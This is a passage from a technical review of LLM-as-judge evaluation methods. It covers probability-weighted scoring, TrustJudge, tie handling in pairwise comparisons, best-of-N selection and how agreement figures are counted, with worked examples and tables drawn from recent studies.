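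### The effect of written reasoning on the spread

Writing an explanation before the score narrows the judgment distribution. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses separately, the standard deviation of its distribution averaged 0.82 points on the 1–9 scale without an explanation and 0.31 with one. Llama's fell from 0.81 to 0.48. When GPT-4o instead chose the better of two responses, its distribution had hardly any spread after an explanation.

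The variance of the scores a judge would give over many runs has two parts. With $R$ for the explanation the judge happens to write,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = E[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid R)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[X \mid R])$$

The probabilities at the end of one reply reflect only the first part. Suppose a judge detects an error in half of its runs, and always gives a 3 when it does and a 5 when it doesn't. Each reply looks certain, although a new run is equally likely to give a 3 or a 5.

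This is why the gains in the table above are smaller when the judge writes an explanation first. Dropping the explanation raised the four judges' average RewardBench accuracy by 6.5 points when the software took the mean, but by only 1.4 when it took the mode. Across both scoring formats, the mean was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases.

The advice to drop explanations has limits. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points without them, and the three small models account for the rest of the gain. Small models mostly needed the explanation when they had to name the better response instead of scoring. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4 percent to 33.4 percent on MT-Bench, far below chance. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried only one reasoning prompt per format, which asked for a short explanation, so their results give no direct evidence about the many newer models that write long reasoning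 before any answer. Developers can also read explanations to find out why a text scored badly.

### TrustJudge

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that a judge may score response A above response B but then choose B, or call a tie, when comparing the two side by side. The paper attributes this partly to whole-number scores, which lose differences present in the judge's probabilities. Its method has the judge rate from 1 to 100, averages the scores weighted by their normalized probabilities, and rescales the result to the original five-point range.

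The test used 10,800 pairs of responses to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which a judge's scores conflicted with its comparison of the two responses.

| Judge | Whole-number score | G-Eval weighting | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65 | 29.50 | 29.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73 | 25.31 | 23.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32 | 15.77 | 14.89 |
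| GPT-4o | 27.95 | 23.18 | 22.60 |

Most of the improvement comes from the older G-Eval method, which lowers the conflict rate by 4.4 to 7.6 percentage points. TrustJudge lowers it by a further 0.4 to 1.6 points. Some of the drop follows from the definition of a conflict. Every pair with equal scores and a clear winner in the comparison counts as one, so the rate falls when weighting removes nearly all of the ties that are common with whole-number scores.

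A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Wang, Song and colleagues checked which method came nearer to reference scores that people had reviewed. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge was nearer than the plain whole number in 45 percent of cases for the smallest judge and in 50 to 57 percent for the others, which is close to chance. It was nearer than G-Eval's weighted score in 60 to 65 percent of cases. But the G-Eval version in this test left out the renormalizing step, so that result reflects the value of the step as much as anything new in TrustJudge.

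The published formulas contain two errors that matter to anyone implementing the method. The first formula exponentiates the probabilities, although the text describes converting them to logits first. Exponentiating probabilities pulls every score towards the middle of the scale, so the two responses at 4.2 and 3.7 would come out at 3.26 and 3.16. The formula that converts scores back to the five-point scale multiplies without adding an offset, so a perfect 100 becomes 4.04 instead of 5. Neither error changes many rankings, but either would invalidate a comparison with human scores on the same scale.

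TrustJudge also covers pairwise comparison. Judges often favour whichever response comes first, so developers commonly run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds up the probability of each verdict over the two orders and picks the verdict with the largest total. Suppose A gets 0.70 and B gets 0.25 in one order, A gets 0.45 and B gets 0.50 in the other, and a tie gets 0.05 each time. TrustJudge picks A, with a total of 1.15 against 0.75 for B, where the usual method would record a tie.

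This had a much larger effect than the scoring part. The test measured the share of four-response sets that contained a contradiction, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, or A equal to B and B equal to C but A not equal to C. That share fell from 32.4 to 8.1 percent for the smallest Llama and from 11.7 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o. Exact agreement with the reference comparisons also rose by between 1.2 and 6.9 points, with the smallest judge gaining the most.

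DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, gave scores that conflicted with its comparisons on 58.8 percent of pairs, about twice the rate of Llama-3.1-8B. TrustJudge lowered the distilled model's rate to 49.3 percent. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge, but a single small model from early 2025 is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

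### What happens if the steps are unequal

A weighted score treats the categories as numbers with equal steps between them. Suppose one response has the distribution (3: 0.55, 5: 0.45) and another gets a 4 with certainty. With the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first response scores 3.9 and ranks below the second. If the top category is worth 6, because an excellent answer is further above a good one than the numbering suggests, the same distribution scores 4.35 and the first response ranks above the second.

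Writing $v_k$ for the value of category $k$ shows when this can happen. The mean is the lowest value plus every step, weighted by the chance of climbing it:

$$E[v_X] = v_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{K} (v_k - v_{k-1})\,P(X \ge k)$$

Compared with the certain 4, the divided response loses 0.55 of the step from 3 to 4 and gains 0.45 of the step from 4 to 5. The certain 4 therefore scores higher when the steps are equal, but the divided response scores higher if the top step is more than 0.55/0.45, or only about 1.22, times as large as the one below.

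In other pairs, one response has at least as high a chance as the other of reaching each category, so it has the higher mean however the categories are spaced. In the earlier pair, for example, the response at (4: 0.8, 5: 0.2) is certain to reach a 4 and has a 20 percent chance of a 5, while the one at (3: 0.3, 4: 0.7) has a 70 percent chance of reaching a 4 and no chance of a 5.

A developer who only needs to rank responses can avoid the assumption by using the *probability of superiority*. This is the chance that a score drawn from the first distribution beats one drawn from the second, minus the chance that it loses:

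$$P(X_1 > X_2) - P(X_1 < X_2)$$

This rule uses only the order of the categories, so the divided response scores 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 against the certain 4 under any spacing. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, the rule was about as accurate as the mean. When GPT-4o and Llama gave no explanation, the accuracy of the two methods never differed by more than 0.4 points on the 1–9 scale, or 0.7 on the 1–99 scale, on either dataset. The rule can produce cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, but this happened in at most 0.6 percent of triplets.

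So unequal steps seem to do little harm when the purpose is to pick the better of two responses. They remain a problem when the number itself matters, such as when averaging a model's scores over a benchmark or applying a pass mark. The probability of superiority does not help in those cases, because it gives no score for a single text.

### Getting hold of the probabilities

Finding the score token is easy if the reply is a single digit. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used local models without asking for an explanation, they wrote the opening of the reply (for example "Rating A:") and read the next token. Otherwise they used the position fixed by the reply format or, failing that, the last position where score tokens held more than half the probability. If no position qualified, they recorded a 1. This default scores a formatting failure as a terrible response, so a developer who copies it should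 count how often such failures occur.

Multi-digit scores need more care. Some models write 10 as one token and others as a 1 followed by a 0. Suppose a model of the second kind, judging on a 1–10 scale, gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 10 and 0.4 to a score of 9. The first token is then "1" with probability 0.6, and reading it as a score of 1 gives a weighted score of 4.2 instead of 9.6. The correct method multiplies the probability of the first digit by that of the second given the first, which can require extra runs of the model. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this problem.

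Commercial interfaces may also return only the most likely tokens. The one that Wang, Zhang and Choi used for GPT-4o returned 20. That is enough to cover nine scores, but on the 1–99 scale without explanations, the returned scores held only 88 to 90 percent of the probability on average. If the returned scores hold 88 percent and have a mean of 80, the true mean could be anywhere from 70.5 to 82.3, depending on where the other 12 percent lies. When the model wrote an explanation first, the returned scores held more than 99 percent because the distribution was narrower.

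Researchers still use weighted scores on long scales. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, studied models that misbehave broadly after training on harmful advice. A GPT-4o judge rated their replies from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and each score was an average of the number tokens, weighted by probability. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Probability missing from the average can change whether a reply near one of these cutoffs counts as misaligned.

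A developer can use the method only if the model's probabilities are available, which for commercial models depends on the provider. Open-weight models run on the developer's own machines give the full distribution. Saxena's 2026 study used probabilities from GPT-4o, and another 2026 study obtained them from Gemini 2.5 Flash through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Both models came out before 2026, so these studies don't show that the same providers offer probabilities for their newest models.

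A developer without access to token probabilities can run the judge repeatedly and average the scores. The standard error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. For the responses with mean scores of 4.2 and 3.7, 20 runs each give averages with standard errors of about 0.1, which is enough to separate them. If the true means were only 0.05 apart and the spreads were the same, the developer would need about 590 runs of each for the difference to equal two standard errors. Token probabilities give the same information in one run, as long as the judge writes no explanation.

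If the judge writes an explanation, repeated runs have an advantage, because each run produces a new one and the average reflects the variation between them. A developer with access to the probabilities can combine the two methods by averaging the weighted scores from several runs.

The sampling settings also matter. In the summary test by Kim and colleagues, sampling did worst in all four comparisons, but they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 10 percent of the probability. With five possible scores, the top one nearly always exceeds 10 percent alone, so all 20 samples should have been the same. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well sampling from the full distribution works.

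### Human disagreement or the model's own uncertainty

Some judges' probabilities are too extreme to be read as forecasts of human ratings, so a probability of 0.6 on a 4 may not mean that six people in ten would give the text a 4. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested three judges that accept images as well as text, using 5,717 answers to questions about pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 0.99 on a single score for 83 percent of the answers, yet its score matched the human one on only 32 percent of them. The other two judges put more than 0.99 on one score for 43 and 26 percent of answers, and matched the human score about as often as Gemini did.

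This also limits the use of weighting. When one score on a 1–5 scale has a probability above 0.99, the weighted score can differ from it by at most 0.04, so for most answers Gemini's weighted score is practically the digit it wrote. The remaining probabilities can still break ties, and they seem to carry information. Kumar and colleagues trained a small network to predict human scores from the logarithms of the five probabilities, then worked out how wide an interval around the prediction had to be to contain the human score 90 percent of the time. Gemini's intervals were the narrowest of the three despite its extreme probabilities. But extracting this information took about 2,900 human scores.

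The most direct evidence on human disagreement is in the appendix to Wang, Zhang and Choi's paper. They used 1,000 responses from *HelpSteer2*, each scored by several people, and gave the judges the dataset's annotation guidelines. The first two columns of the table show the rank correlation between the spread of the human scores and the spread of the judge's distribution. The last two show how far GPT-4o's output was from the distribution of human scores. This is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the scale.

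| Quality | Correlation of spreads, GPT-4o | Correlation of spreads, Llama-3.1-8B | Distance, most likely score only | Distance, full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.218 | 0.188 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.211 | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.186 | 0.179 |

For all five qualities, GPT-4o's full distribution was closer to the human scores than its single most likely score was. But almost any way of spreading out a single score would bring it closer to a set of scores that vary. The correlation between the judge's spread and how much people disagreed is a better test. It was weak for three qualities and absent for complexity and verbosity, even though the distances fell for those two as well.

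Results on MT-Bench were similar. The judges' separate scores for two responses weakly predicted whether people would disagree about which was better, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.24. Using the full distribution brought the judges little closer to the human votes. The distributions also have the wrong shape for some kinds of disagreement. If half the raters love an answer and half hate it, the human scores have two peaks, but GPT-4o's distributions on the 1–9 scale almost always had one. Two or more peaks were common only on the 1–99 scale, where they mostly reflect the model's tendency to give multiples of 5.

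The intervals that Kumar and colleagues calculated instead measure how far a prediction based on the judge's probabilities tends to miss the human score. For the judge LLaVA-Critic-7B, the intervals averaged 3.05 points wide on the picture questions, where the maximum is 4, but only 0.68 on Polaris, a set of image captions. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task and the quality of the human scores. The two datasets differ in both respects. Polaris has a single kind of task and averages the scores of at least three people, while the picture questions cover 14 kinds of task and have one rater each. With only one human score per answer, a wide interval could come from a poor judge, an unusual rater or a question on which people disagree.

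## Comparison studies with a tie option

When a rater scores texts one at a time, two texts tie if they get the same score, but in a pairwise comparison the rater must choose a tie. In the studies below, people chose a tie in about a seventh to a third of comparisons, while model judges ranged from almost never choosing one to almost always choosing one.

### What a tie can mean

Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, studied votes from Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. One user there typed only "Potatoes". One model replied with the history and nutritional value of potatoes, the other with cooking methods and varieties. The user preferred the answer about cooking, but someone else could have called a tie for any of these reasons:

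- The answers are equally good.
- Both are bad, because the person wanted to know how to grow potatoes.
- The person can't tell which is better, since nothing in the question shows whether history or cooking matters more.
- One answer is better, but by too little to matter.

A developer collecting good answers for training would keep two equally good ones and discard two bad ones. More raters might settle a pair that one person can't decide on, but would be wasted on a difference nobody cares about.

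Most forms put several of these meanings under one label. Search Arena is a partial exception, with separate buttons for two good answers and two bad ones. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a statistical method for combining conflicting verdicts from people and model judges, uses a single tie label for ties, ambiguity and "effective equivalence". A person and a model judge who both choose a tie on a form with a single tie label may still disagree about the two texts.

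### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

The Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of pairwise comparison, gives each text a positive strength $\lambda$. Text A beats text B with probability $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$. The model doesn't allow ties, but two extensions from around 1970 do.

Rao and Kupper's version, which Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, adapt for training language models, has a zone of indifference. The rater perceives the difference $\ln\lambda_A - \ln\lambda_B$ with some random noise, and picks a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold $\alpha$. With $\phi = e^{\alpha}$,

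$$P(A) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \phi\lambda_B}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\phi^2-1)\,\lambda_A\lambda_B}{(\lambda_A+\phi\lambda_B)(\phi\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}$$

Davidson's version treats the tie as a third competitor, whose strength depends on the other two and on a parameter $v$:

$$P(A) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+v\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{v\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+v\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}$$

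If the texts are equally strong, the strengths cancel and Davidson's tie probability is

$$t = \frac{v}{2+v}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{2t}{1-t}$$

A person who calls a tie on 20 percent of equal pairs has a $v$ of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A judge that calls a tie on 4 percent of the same pairs has a $v$ of 0.08/0.96 = 0.083, a sixth as large, so the two raters use the tie option differently. For equal texts, Rao and Kupper's model gives a tie probability of $(\phi-1)/(\phi+1)$, which equals $v/(2+v)$ when $\phi = 1+v$.

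The models' predictions differ once the texts are unequal. The table shows each model's predictions when A is three times as strong as B, meaning A would win 75 percent of the time without a tie option.

| Model and tie rate on equal texts | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 20% | 61.7% | 17.8% | 20.6% | 75.0% |
| Davidson, 4% | 72.4% | 3.5% | 24.1% | 75.0% |
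| Rao–Kupper, 20% | 66.7% | 15.2% | 18.2% | 78.6% |
| Rao–Kupper, 4% | 73.5% | 3.0% | 23.5% | 75.7% |

In Davidson's model, dropping the ties recovers the original 75 percent for any value of $v$. In Rao and Kupper's model, dropping them makes A look stronger than it is, and more so for a rater who often calls ties. Under this model, dropping ties would therefore give different win rates to two raters who have the same view of the texts but call ties at different rates.

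These calculations need the tie rate on equal texts, but studies report the rate over a mixture of pairs. A low overall rate can also come from a rater who sees large differences. In Davidson's model, a judge with a $v$ of 0.5 would call a tie only 4.7 percent of the time if it considered one text a hundred times as strong as the other. Comparing a person and a judge on the same pairs rules out the texts themselves as the reason their tie rates differ, but it doesn't show whether the judge is reluctant to call ties or exaggerates the differences between texts.

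Forced choices are even less informative. Zhang and colleagues prove that they are compatible with any tie rate. If 60 percent of raters choose A on a form without a tie option, perhaps nobody saw a tie, or perhaps 35 percent preferred A, 15 percent preferred B, and the other half saw a tie and picked at random. Human data from such a form can't show how often a judge should call ties.

### How often people call ties

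Guo and colleagues counted ties in 29.4 percent of a published set of Chatbot Arena conversations, a figure that combines ties between good answers and ties between bad ones. On Search Arena, users rated 20.5 percent of 5,103 single-turn comparisons (one question, one reply from each model) as ties between good answers and another 11.4 percent as ties between bad answers. People who compared short debate arguments called ties less often, in 14 to 18 percent of cases.

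Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties are more common between closely matched models, whose win rates against each other are near 50 percent. Davidson's model predicts the same pattern, though a gentle one. With a $v$ of 0.5, the tie rate falls from 20 percent for equally strong models to 18 percent when one would win three times in four, and 13 percent when it would win nine times in ten.

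However, Lee's margins describe pairs of models, and two models of equal overall strength can still write very different answers to one question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), a paper about arena rankings, suggests that some ties instead occur because the question is easy enough for both models to answer well, whichever is stronger. A draw may therefore reflect the question's difficulty more than the models' relative strength, so the paper questions the usual practice of moving two models' ratings closer together after a draw.

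Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 list the facts that a good reply should contain for comparisons in the Search Arena data, about 12.5 per comparison, and check which of them each answer supported. When people called a tie between good answers, the difference between the two answers' fact scores peaked around zero. When people preferred one answer, it tended to contain more of the facts. But the distributions of score differences for the three outcomes (A wins, B wins, tie) overlapped heavily. They were only 0.21 to 0.31 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). So equal content explains some human ties, but many people also called a tie between answers with different amounts of information, or preferred one of two answers with the same amount.

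### How often model judges call ties

GPT-4.1 also judged the same Search Arena comparisons directly, writing a short explanation and then choosing A, B or a tie. It chose a tie in 4.25 percent of them, while people did so in 31.9 percent, counting both kinds of tie.

Part of this difference may come from the prompt's instruction to call a tie if the answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Two bad answers with different mistakes don't fit that description, nor do two equally good answers with different content. The users had no such rule. The experiment shows that this judge calls too few ties with this prompt, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 would do so under a definition closer to the buttons the users had.

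GPT-4.1's few ties carry some information. The published counts imply that it was about four times as likely to call a tie when people had called one as when they had chosen a winner (about 9 percent versus 2 percent). It still missed about nine out of ten human ties.

Other judges call far too many ties. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open-weight models compare 13,952 pairs of debate arguments on logic, rhetoric and dialectic (how much an argument helps to resolve a disagreement). Crowdworkers had already judged the same pairs and called ties in 14.4 percent of cases for logic, 17.6 percent for rhetoric and 15.6 percent for dialectic. The models used three prompts: a basic question about which argument was stronger, a version with an example of each verdict, and a version with more specific questions, such as which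 argument had better premises. The table gives the percentage of ties for logic, rhetoric and dialectic, in that order, for five of the models.

| Judge | Basic prompt | With examples | With specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81 / 55 / 70 | 1 / 1 / 63 | 92 / 83 / 74 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 51 / 27 / 26 | 12 / 13 / 11 | 15 / 28 / 16 |
| Llama-8B | 22 / 12 / 19 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 35 / 24 / 33 |
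| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 / 4 / 10 | 20 / 13 / 10 | 7 / 15 / 16 |
| Llama-70B | 2 / 1 / 3 | 4 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 4 |

Mistral-7B was the only one of the 12 models to call ties more than 60 percent of the time. Its ties seem to have been a default answer under some prompts rather than judgments that the arguments were equal. When the prompt included examples, it called almost no ties on logic and chose the second argument in 95 percent of cases. On rhetoric, it chose the first argument in 85 percent of cases.

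Llama-70B agreed with people best, although it called the fewest ties. With examples in the prompt, its verdict matched the crowdworker's on 53 percent of pairs. On logic, it called ties on 3.8 percent of pairs, while people called them on 14.4 percent, so calling too few ties accounts for at most 11 of the 47 percentage points of disagreement. The rest comes from pairs where it chose the argument the person didn't, or called a tie when the person didn't. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so there is no figure for agreement between people, and it is unclear how much better a judge could do.

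Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.493 for Llama-70B, but this overstates the agreement. In their results, random guessing has a kappa of 0.286, when it should be about zero. The usual formula gives about 0.19 for Llama-70B's verdicts on logic.

Some ties came from the voting procedure. Each model judged every pair three times, and the software recorded a tie if the runs gave three different answers. For Mistral-22B with examples, ties made up 8.8 percent of the final verdicts on average, and three-way splits happened on 7.7 percent of pairs. Nearly nine in ten of its ties therefore came from pairs on which only one of the three runs had resulted in a tie.

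These open models were all released by early 2025, and GPT-4.1 dates from the same year, so the rates may not apply to current judges. The same model's tie rate could change from 81 to 1 percent with the prompt, so a developer has reason to measure the rate again after changing the prompt or model.

### Tied scores in best-of-N selection

Ties are a practical problem in *best-of-N* selection, where a model writes several responses to one prompt, a judge scores them, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. If several responses share the top score, the software must choose among them at random. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much these ties worsen selection.

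The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses. Two came from the same version of Llama-3.3-70B, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5, set to temperature 0, scored each response separately on a scale from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared GPT-5's choices with reference scores supplied with the data, taking those scores as given.

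GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. However, most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts (74 percent for the judge and 81 percent for the reference). Some prompts lead to poor responses from every model, and the judge can recognise this without being able to tell which response is best. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from the scores for that prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27.

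To measure the effect on selection, Landesberg used the *recovery rate*:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best possible choice} - \text{random choice}}$$

Each term is the average reference score of the selected responses. Suppose four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the selected response has an average reference score of about 0.74, the same as a random choice, so recovery is zero. In the experiment, selecting by GPT-5's scores recovered 21.0 percent of the possible gain (95 percent interval 18.9 to 23.3) and found the best response for 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with about 25 percent for guessing.

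GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and 67 percent of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied, compared with 16 percent under the reference scores. At least two responses shared the top score for 99 percent of the prompts, so the software nearly always had to choose among them at random.

A judge might give two responses the same score because it detects no difference, or because its scores are too coarse to show one. To separate these explanations, Landesberg had GPT-5 also compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly, with the options A, B and tie.

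| Method | Ties | Agreement, ties left out | Agreement, ties as half right | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores from 0 to 100 | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 had given both responses the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference scores favoured one. In the direct comparison, it picked a winner in 97.9 percent of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5 percent. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3 percent for pairs with similar reference scores to 94.1 percent for pairs with very different ones. GPT-5 could therefore detect a difference in most of these pairs when it saw both responses together.

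The judge may have noticed the difference only when it saw the responses side by side. The token probabilities behind its separate scores could help show whether it had already picked up on the difference when scoring them. In the earlier tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o's probability-weighted scores favoured the right response in 72 percent of the pairs that were tied on its most likely scores. That is not far below GPT-5's 78.5 percent here, though the judges and the data were different.

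Landesberg also sorted GPT-5's scores into 20 bins to test whether coarse scores were the cause. Recovery hardly changed, and Landesberg concludes that coarseness is not the whole explanation. But GPT-5 was already using only about 20 values, so the binning could hardly have made a difference, and a better test would make the scores finer.

The gains from direct comparison may also be smaller in practice. Of the 7,000 pairs, 500 included a deliberately unhelpful response, and these pairs raised overall recovery. Choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four, and Landesberg found that direct comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four responses and a limited number of judge calls. Comparing every pair among four responses takes six calls, or twelve if each pair is judged in both orders, while scoring each response separately takes four.

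Direct comparison also seems to produce too few ties. GPT-5 judged 3.9 percent of the 7,000 pairs to be ties, while the reference scores tied on 16 percent of the pairs in the main test. This does no harm in best-of-N selection, which has to pick one response even when two are equal, but it is a problem if the developer wants the judge to reproduce human labels, because the judge records a preference where people had none.

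### Three ways to produce ties

Offering a tie option is the most direct way to get ties, but the results above show how much their frequency depends on the judge and the prompt. Developers can also infer ties from a judge's other answers.

One way is the common practice of recording a tie when the verdict changes with the order of the texts. The model in *BayesJudge* helps to explain what such a tie measures. It writes $\theta$ for the judge's preference for text A, and $\beta$ for its preference for whichever text comes first. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

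$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

with A first and B first, respectively. If $\beta$ is larger than $\theta$, the judge leans towards the first text in both orders and its verdict flips. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The log-odds are 1.6 when A comes first and −0.4 when it comes second, so a judge that always gives its likelier verdict chooses A and then B. The software records a tie, although the average of the two log-odds is 0.6, which corresponds to a 65 percent preference for A.

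The number of ties this method produces thus depends on the judge's position bias. A strongly biased judge will "tie" texts that clearly differ in quality, while an unbiased judge that always gives its likelier verdict will almost never produce a tie. If the judge samples its verdicts, random variation adds more ties. But even an unbiased judge that is equally likely to choose either text, and never calls a tie itself, will choose the same text in both orders half the time. These ties may be a useful sign that the verdict is unreliable, but they don't necessarily correspond to what people mean by a tie.

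Zhang and colleagues use the two orders to estimate the bias instead. Adding the log-odds gives $4\theta$ and subtracting them gives $4\beta$, which separates the judge's preference from the effect of position. This assumes that the judge's bias toward the first text is equally strong for every pair.

The third method is to score both texts and count them as tied if the scores are close enough. With whole-number scores, two texts can tie by getting the same score. Guo and colleagues found equal scores in 17.0 percent of pairs in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did the scoring. Some datasets don't keep these ties. In a version of UltraFeedback prepared for training on preferences, 12.1 percent of pairs had equal scores. One of these pairs consists of two correct answers to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois. Both have a score of 8.5, but the dataset labels one as preferred.

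Probability-weighted scores almost never tie exactly, so the developer has to choose a minimum gap. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper about automatic measures of translation quality, proposed fitting this gap to human judgments. Its method gives a measure credit for predicting human ties as well as human preferences, then chooses the gap with the highest accuracy. A small invented example shows why the fitting rule matters:

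| Pair | Judge's score for A minus its score for B | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | Tie |
| 2 | 0.10 | A |
| 3 | 0.30 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.40 | A |
| 5 | −0.60 | B |

If the developer counts differences of up to 0.05 as ties, the judge matches four of the five human verdicts but produces only one tie. With 0.10, it produces two ties, the same number as the people, but matches only three verdicts. With 0.30, it matches four verdicts but produces three ties. Reproducing the human tie rate doesn't guarantee ties on the same pairs, and the gap that matches the most verdicts may produce too many or too few ties.

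Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used a different rule for their fact scores. They tested minimum score gaps for a win from 0.05 to 0.15 and chose 0.07 because it split human ties most evenly among "A wins", "B wins" and "tie". About two thirds of human ties therefore get a winner. The gap is also narrow, because with 12 or 13 facts per comparison, one extra fact changes the score by about 0.08, which is enough to break a tie. When the researchers built the fact list from the two answers alone, the list was shorter and each fact counted for more, so they raised the gap to 0.1.

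A fitted gap should transfer only to similar texts with the same judge and prompt. The developer also has to test it on human verdicts that were not used to fit it.

### Ties in agreement figures

Suppose a judge picks a winner on a share $d$ of the pairs where people had a preference, and is right on a share $a$ of those. There are three common ways to report its agreement with people:

- Leaving out the judge's ties gives $a$.
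- Counting each tie as half right gives $da + (1-d)/2$.
- Counting ties as wrong gives $da$.

The table applies all three to the studies above. Landesberg reports the first two figures for GPT-5. The rest are calculated from the published numbers, so they are approximate. For GPT-5, "agreement" means agreement with the reference scores.

| Judge | Ties left out | Ties half right | Ties wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
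| GPT-5 scores, 5,000 prompts | 67.6% | 55.2% | 20% |
| GPT-5 scores, 7,000 pairs | 75.2% | 60.5% | 31% |
| GPT-5 direct comparison, 7,000 pairs | 81.1% | 80.6% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 direct comparison, Search Arena | 67.6% | 67.2% | 66% |
| Fact scores, Search Arena | 69.5% | 65.0% | 54% |

How ties are counted can decide which method looks better. On Search Arena, the fact scores beat GPT-4.1's direct verdicts by about two points when ties are left out, and lose by two when ties count as half. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1 reversed the human preference more often, in 1,102 comparisons against 817. But it also agreed with the human preference more often, in 2,298 against 1,862. Both differences are largely because GPT-4.1 almost always chose a winner, while the fact scores tied on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

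For best-of-N selection between two responses, it is natural to count ties as half right, since a coin toss will settle them. When a person reviews every tie, accuracy on the remaining pairs and the number of ties matter more. A judge that decides only a tenth of the pairs saves the reviewer little work, even if it is right on 95 percent of those it decides.

All the figures in the table exclude pairs that people rated as ties. If those pairs are included, and the judge is correct on them only when it also calls a tie, GPT-4.1's agreement on Search Arena drops from 66 percent to about 48 percent. Excluding human ties also makes the test easier because, as Lee's result implies, it tends to remove comparisons between closely matched models. This is reasonable when a study tests whether a judge can recognise clear preferences, but the results don't show that the judge could replace people who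 are allowed to call ties.

The same choice affects win rates. If model A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, B wins 20 and 20 are ties, A's win rate is 75 percent without the ties and 70 percent if each tie counts as half a win. Ocampo and colleagues turn each tie into two comparisons, with one full win for each side, before they rank the arguments. That would give A 80 wins out of 120, or 67 percent. Judges with different tie rates can give different win rates for the same two models even if they agree on every clear case.

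Lee drops ties when calculating how many judgments a study needs, because they don't indicate which model is better. Detecting a win rate that differs from one half by $\delta$ with 90 percent probability takes about $2.63/\delta^2$ judgments. At a win rate of 56 percent, that is 731 judgments with a winner. If 30 percent of votes are ties, the study has to collect about 1,044 votes in total.

Counting each tie as half a win shrinks the margin from 0.06 to 0.042, and the same formula then gives 1,491 votes. That number is too high because the formula assumes that every vote is a win or a loss. Votes vary less when some are half-wins, and correcting for this brings the requirement back to about 1,044. Counting ties this way therefore makes the difference between two models look smaller without making it harder to detect.

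## Preference strength in comparisons and in training

Preference strength is easy to confuse with *confidence* (how sure a rater is that answer A is better than answer B) or *vote share* (the proportion of raters who prefer A). Suppose ten people compare two pairs of answers, and a developer codes "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 3, with a minus sign when the rater prefers B.

| Pair | Verdicts | Share preferring A | Mean grade |
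|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ten say A is slightly better | 100% | 1.0 |
| Second | Six say A is much better, four say B is much better | 60% | 0.6 |

A's lead in vote share is much bigger in the first pair, but the two pairs have similar mean grades. Neither measure shows that everyone cared about the choice in the second pair and nobody did in the first.

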